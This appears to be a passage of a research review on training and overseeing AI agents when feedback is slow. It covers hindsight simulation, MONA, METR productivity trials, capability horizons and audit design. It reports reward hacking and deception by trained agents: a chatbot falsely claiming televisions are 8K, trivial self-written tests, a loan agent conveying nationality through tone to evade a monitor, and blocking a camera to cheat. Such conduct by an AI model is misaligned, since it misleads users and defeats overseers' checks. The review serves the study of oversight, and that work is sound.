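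### Showing evaluators the consequences

People often rate advice before they see its results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, and can learn about the three on offer only by asking the chatbot, which has the full specifications. In ordinary training, the customer chooses and then rates the chatbot immediately. In "hindsight simulation", the customer rates the chatbot only after a language model has simulated what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television isn't 8K. Another language model stood in for the customers during training.

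Liang and colleagues scored each choice by how well it served the customer. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when the cheapest suitable item is $800 scores 0.8. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while this score fell below zero. In one example, none of three televisions was 8K. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two were, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none was.

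The researchers then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the choice served the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

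The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. A chatbot's misleading description can change what customers expect from a television, but not what the simulation shows after they buy it, so training stops rewarding the chatbot for lying. However, a simulation that always overrates expensive televisions would still teach the chatbot to recommend them, and more training wouldn't correct this.

In addition, those of the 200 people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had talked out of buying a suitable television would not have known to give the chatbot a lower rating.

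A larger problem is that nobody has a record of what will happen to a large program over the next year, the way a shop has a list of which televisions are 8K. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss the causes at work in long, complicated processes. They tested the method only on advice about purchases, restaurants and courses, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

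### Rewarding only the next step and the overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue for keeping later consequences out of the reward altogether. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, an action earns only

$$r^I + r^A,$$

its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment, made without seeing what happens next, of how useful it will be later. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step.

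An agent might write tests for a program and then write the program. Thorough tests and trivial ones both earn a reward of 0.9 for being correct. The program then earns 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. In ordinary training, the thorough tests get a total of 1.4 and the trivial ones get 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, both get 0.9, so trivial tests have no advantage even if the overseer never notices that they are trivial.

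Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

| Task | How the agent could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program | Write tests that are correct but trivial | Higher measured score, worse programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
| Remove the nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hint at the nationality | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not |
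| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | Block the camera and push in two | Cheated 91.5% of the time | Never cheated |

In the invented data, nationality always indicated the right decision. The loan agent learned to hide its cheating by describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances sceptically, then basing its decision on the tone. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this.

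MONA's loss of performance is partly intended. Without nationality, the best clue was the applicant's cash flow, which indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. The MONA agent did about as well as anyone could without the forbidden information. But MONA would also stop an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and understood how good it was only after the game. The team judged that the risks from the systems of early 2025 were too limited to justify this loss of performance, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

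Agents may lose more performance when the overseer is a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the camera results from the original team's data, then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath's training run was hundreds of times shorter than the original, so the low rate may mostly reflect too little training.

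MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. An agent's final report is a single action, so if the overseer believes a false report, MONA rewards it, as any other training method would. MONA could still discourage some of the behaviour behind false reports. An agent that deletes a failing test would gain nothing from the clean results that follow, unless the overseer had approved of the deletion.

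### Whether to train on consequences

Hindsight simulation and MONA lead to opposite advice for trainers. Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see the consequences, while Farquhar and colleagues warn that basing approval on consequences can bring the cheating back. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan agent's rewritten applications and using the results as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone.

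The two results are compatible if the effect of using outcomes depends on whether they measure what people want. A customer who ends up with a suitable television has got what she wanted, so showing evaluators that outcome made the chatbot more honest. In the loan task, the score rewarded discrimination, so including the outcome in the approval rewarded it too. Much of the work people give coding agents falls between these cases. User complaints a year later measure a program's quality fairly well, but tests the agent wrote itself do not.

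The four methods deal with delay, noise and opacity differently:

| Method | Delay | Noise | Opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for accurate confidence | Has to wait for the real outcome | Averages out over many attempts | Treats the recorded outcome as true |
| Grading steps | Short if graders judge unfinished work, longer if they need the whole attempt | Less random credit for each step, but graders make random errors | Shows which steps helped, but trains in the grader's consistent mistakes |
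| Hindsight simulation | Replaces the wait with a simulation | The simulation's random errors average out | Reveals consequences that evaluators would miss, if the simulation includes them |
| MONA | Doesn't wait for later outcomes | Random errors in approval make the task harder to learn | Stops agents from setting up later cheating, but keeps the overseer's blind spots |

Only the first method directly trains what the agent says about its chances, so trainers could combine it with any of the others. An agent trained with MONA, for example, could state its confidence at each step, and the trainer could reward those statements when the results came in. But if that reward also influenced its actions, the agent could learn to fail on purpose to make its predictions come true, as a model can when trained on the Brier score alone.

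### What has been tried, and what would settle it

No published study seems to have used any of these four methods to train one of the leading models of late 2026. The training experiments on confidence, step grading and hindsight used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. MONA's language tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, on tasks with only two steps. *The Verification Horizon*, by the team behind the Qwen models, provides the nearest evidence for grading at a major developer. It reports gains from several kinds of reward, including user feedback and an AI agent that checks other agents' long tasks. Other companies may use similar methods without publishing the results.

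A direct comparison would need tasks in which early mistakes show up late. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has tasks close to this, in which coding agents keep building on their own programs and most checks on later steps also re-test earlier work. Researchers could train copies of one capable model with the same amount of computation, one on final results alone and one with each of the four methods. They would keep some of the later checks out of training and use them to measure the quality of the work.

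The researchers could then vary the three faults separately. The trainer would receive the results after one step or after ten, with a tenth of them reversed at random, or with failures counted only when the agent admitted them. Besides running the hidden checks, the researchers would measure false claims in the agents' reports and how well each agent's confidence distinguished its good attempts at a task from its bad ones. Any model that judged the reports should come from a different family than the graders used in training, because *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using the same family for both makes the test circular.

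The researchers would need roughly 1,570 independent attempts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two methods that each succeed about half the time. They would also need several training runs per method, whereas Hathidara's live experiments used only one for each version of the reward.

If delay is the main problem, step grading should help most when results come ten steps late. If graders are too easy to fool, the agent's step scores should rise while it passes fewer hidden checks. To choose between MONA and hindsight simulation, the researchers could let the agents write the training tests in half of the runs and write the tests themselves in the other half. MONA should do better when the agents write the tests, and hindsight simulation should do better when the researchers write them, especially on projects where the best early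 decisions look odd to an overseer.

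## Whether overseers can tell how well delegated work is going

People who hand work to AI agents are learners too. They have to judge how capable an agent is, how much time it saves them and how good they are at catching its mistakes. They rely largely on the agent's own report, which often makes the work sound better than it is. They rarely see how the same task would have gone without the agent.

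### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, made this comparison in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for about five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and were then randomly assigned to do it one way or the other. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

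The table applies the average results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists and machine-learning experts | 61–62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

Becker and colleagues calculated the slowdown from the developers' own records of their hours. But each developer completed only about 15 tasks. The 95% interval for the whole trial ran from 2% to 39% more time. With a sixteenth of the data, the interval for one developer would be about four times as wide, from about a third less time to more than twice as much time. A sensible person with so little evidence would have stayed close to her forecast, so the developers' main mistake was probably the forecast.

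They were wrong about what the tool would do for them, but much better at judging which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated 0.64 with the time a task took when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they couldn't.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to smaller projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well help.

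### Why the follow-up was harder to interpret

The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) describes a second trial, begun that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these estimates.

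The trial was missing many of the cases in which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI.

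Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts eight of them to nine hours each and the other two to one hour each. If she submits only the first eight to the trial, it will measure a saving of 10%, although AI would save her 26% across all ten. Adding more developers who select tasks the same way would make the 10% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 26%.

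Time also became harder to record because some developers ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, found speed-ups of 5% to 25% depending on the context. That range may reflect the limits of the data more than the effects of the tools.

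### Small tasks and a growing habit

People misjudge what AI saves them even on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 participants, using tasks such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them either alone or with the chatbot GPT-4o.

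| | Predicted time | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Like the developers, these people judged their own speed well but the tool's effect badly. Even the 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people about 10 seconds slower, mostly because writing a prompt took so long.

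In the third study, Yu and colleagues assigned participants to do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on average it was.

Experience with the tool therefore made people's judgment slightly worse. Delay wasn't the cause, because they had just finished the tasks. But the timer was hidden, and they hadn't done the same tasks both with and without the tool. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the later use may have been inertia, and they measured that use only within one session. The tasks were also far smaller than the ones people give to agents.

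### More code than finished software

An overseer could rely on counts of work done instead of impressions. In programming, many of these counts are available immediately. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

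| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted commits would see a rise of 180%, six times the rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs start at 1 and count equally, a single stage of production with that elasticity looks like this:

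$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac12 c^{-3} + \tfrac12 h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $c$ is code and $h$ is human effort. Raising $c$ to 2.8 raises output by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data don't show which. An overseer who sees a disappointing late measure likewise can't tell whether the benefit is missing or slow to appear.

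The study wasn't a randomised trial, although developers who adopted AI tools had followed the same trend as other developers before adopting them. It measured quality only by how much people used the software, and it left out programs that companies write for themselves.

### Agents that outgrow the tests

Tests of what agents can do are also becoming less informative. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks whose answers can be checked.

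Measuring how long a task takes people requires paying people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. Test sets therefore contain few long tasks, and their lengths are often guesses. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that when METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

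ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever assumptions the analysis used. The horizons were much less certain. If the human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical specialists by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon measured at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. An overseer can therefore be fairly confident that agents are improving quickly, but much less confident about which tasks today's agents can handle.

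Work that depends on judgment is harder still to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) recounts that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR nonetheless rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These scores are the opinions of experts who haven't yet seen how the tests would perform in use.

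Figures from inside companies don't settle the matter either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. But real work is messier than a benchmark, and people disagree about what the gap means.

Even close access may not be enough for overseers to tell how well delegated work is going. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders know less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

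### Safety research without timely results

AI safety research may have the slowest feedback of all. A method for keeping AI under human control may be meant for systems far more capable than today's, and nobody will know for certain whether it works until those systems exist.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that trial and error won't find some of the failures that matter most. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. They can't do this if the first serious failure is too destructive to allow another attempt, or if nobody notices the failure. Wentworth thinks training on human approval makes unnoticed failures more likely. He wants researchers to focus on these cases, since people will probably manage the problems that trial and error can solve.

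Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, starts from the same difficulty in *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023) but treats feedback as something researchers can build. They could practise on hard puzzles with known answers, such as physics problems, and write down how sure they are before checking. They would then look for exercises closer to their real work.

Critics reply that this suits engineering better than early science. A bridge builder knows what a working bridge is, while researchers in a young field are still working out which questions to ask. If they favour quick results, they may drop slow but important ideas, much as the factory managers dropped maintenance. Skill at puzzles may also carry over poorly, as it did for the anagram players described earlier. Still, it takes little effort for a researcher to write down how confident she is, and she can do that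 for slow projects too.

Other researchers hold that we can already learn a good deal from experiments on current models. It didn't take a disaster to discover that agents claim to have read files they never opened. Researchers can also create a problem deliberately and see who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what the goal was. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not.

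Such experiments give prompt, clear feedback on a method of inspection, because the researchers know the right answer. But researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and Wentworth is worried about the ones they haven't. The experiments are therefore more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. A method that misses a planted fault in a current model is a poor choice for a more capable one, but even if it finds the fault, it might still miss something that a future system does differently. A success is more reassuring the more closely later failures resemble today's, and researchers have no outcomes yet from which to learn how close the resemblance will be.

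### Writing predictions down

An overseer might forget how sure she was that an agent's work was sound and remember her judgment as better than it was, much as the shop managers misremembered their rankings. She can at least prevent this by writing down the probability that the work is sound before she checks it, then comparing that number with what she finds.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, publicly predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below roughly 40. Less than two months later, a new model had raised the record from about 5 hours to about 12, and she judged her forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is only slightly above her central guess, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then. Her forecast looks better now than it did in March, which readers can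 tell only because she published the numbers.

Recording predictions won't by itself correct an overseer's judgment. The developers in METR's first trial forecast how long each task would take and still wrongly believed afterward that AI had saved them time. The overseer also needs to see her predictions summarized beside the results, as in the calibration training described earlier.

An overseer who wants to know whether delegation saves time also needs some tasks, chosen at random, to be done without it. METR's trial of 246 tasks had a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and halving that would take about 1,000 tasks. She would have to choose the tasks before randomly assigning them and keep anyone from withdrawing them afterwards, which the second trial had trouble doing.

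### Auditing a random sample in depth

Most overseers look hardest at the work that seems suspicious. This finds more faults per hour, but it doesn't show how common faults are in work that looks fine. An overseer can estimate that by checking a random sample. Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them with a serious hidden fault. If the overseer picks 60 at random and examines each thoroughly, she has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If she finds three, the true rate is probably between 1% and 14%. If she finds none, it is probably below 5%.

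These figures assume that she catches every fault in the work she examines. If she catches only half, finding none in 60 pieces rules out only fault rates above about 10%. She may therefore learn less from a quick look at 600 pieces than from a careful look at 60, especially if the quick look means reading the agent's reports.

In their trial, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, at intervals of about ten seconds. The labels showed how AI had changed the developers' working day, which the total times could not. The researchers also found three cases, in one set of 54 recordings, where somebody had broken the rules about AI use.

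Audits can also change behaviour. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages were told in advance that the government would certainly audit their project, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Independent engineers then estimated what each road had cost, partly by digging up samples. Knowing that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by eight percentage points. This is good evidence for auditing people, but it doesn't show that an agent would work more carefully if told to expect an audit.

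### Returning to old work

Some faults appear only when other people build on a program or rely on a report, so an overseer could recheck a random sample of work after six months or a year. She should check each piece at the same age, because faults in recent work have had less time to appear. If she waits for complaints instead, she will learn nothing about work that drew none, including work that nobody used.

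No published trial seems to have tested whether such reviews make people better at overseeing agents. The evidence for them is indirect and comes from cases like the app marketplaces, where early counts looked much better than later ones.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, so a fault that a review finds in year-old work is weak evidence about the agent now in use. The overseer's habits probably change more slowly. If her checks missed a certain kind of fault last year and she still checks the same way, she can expect to miss it again. She may therefore learn more from old work about her own checking than about the agent.

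### Choosing checkers that make different mistakes

A second check helps most when it fails on different work from the first. If 100 pieces of work are faulty and the first checker misses 30 of them, the second can add to the faults found only by catching some of those 30.

| Second checker | Misses on its own | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Makes unrelated mistakes | 30 | 9 |
| Repeats 80% of the first checker's misses | 30 | 24 |
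| Weaker, but makes unrelated mistakes | 40 | 12 |

The weaker checker is the better choice here if its mistakes are unrelated. Likewise, in the experiments on agents' memories, the checker that looked up outside evidence helped most.

Checkers can differ in what they see as well as in how they judge. The team that failed to find the hidden goal had less access than the others, and a reader of final reports will miss faults that running the program would reveal. Becker and colleagues checked the hours developers reported against screen recordings and excluded tasks where the two differed by more than 20%.

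The overseer can't tell from agreement alone whether two checkers are right or are missing the same faults. She can find out by planting known faults in some of the work and counting how many both checkers miss. Doing this regularly also gives her prompt, clear results about her own checking, at least for the kinds of fault she has thought to plant.
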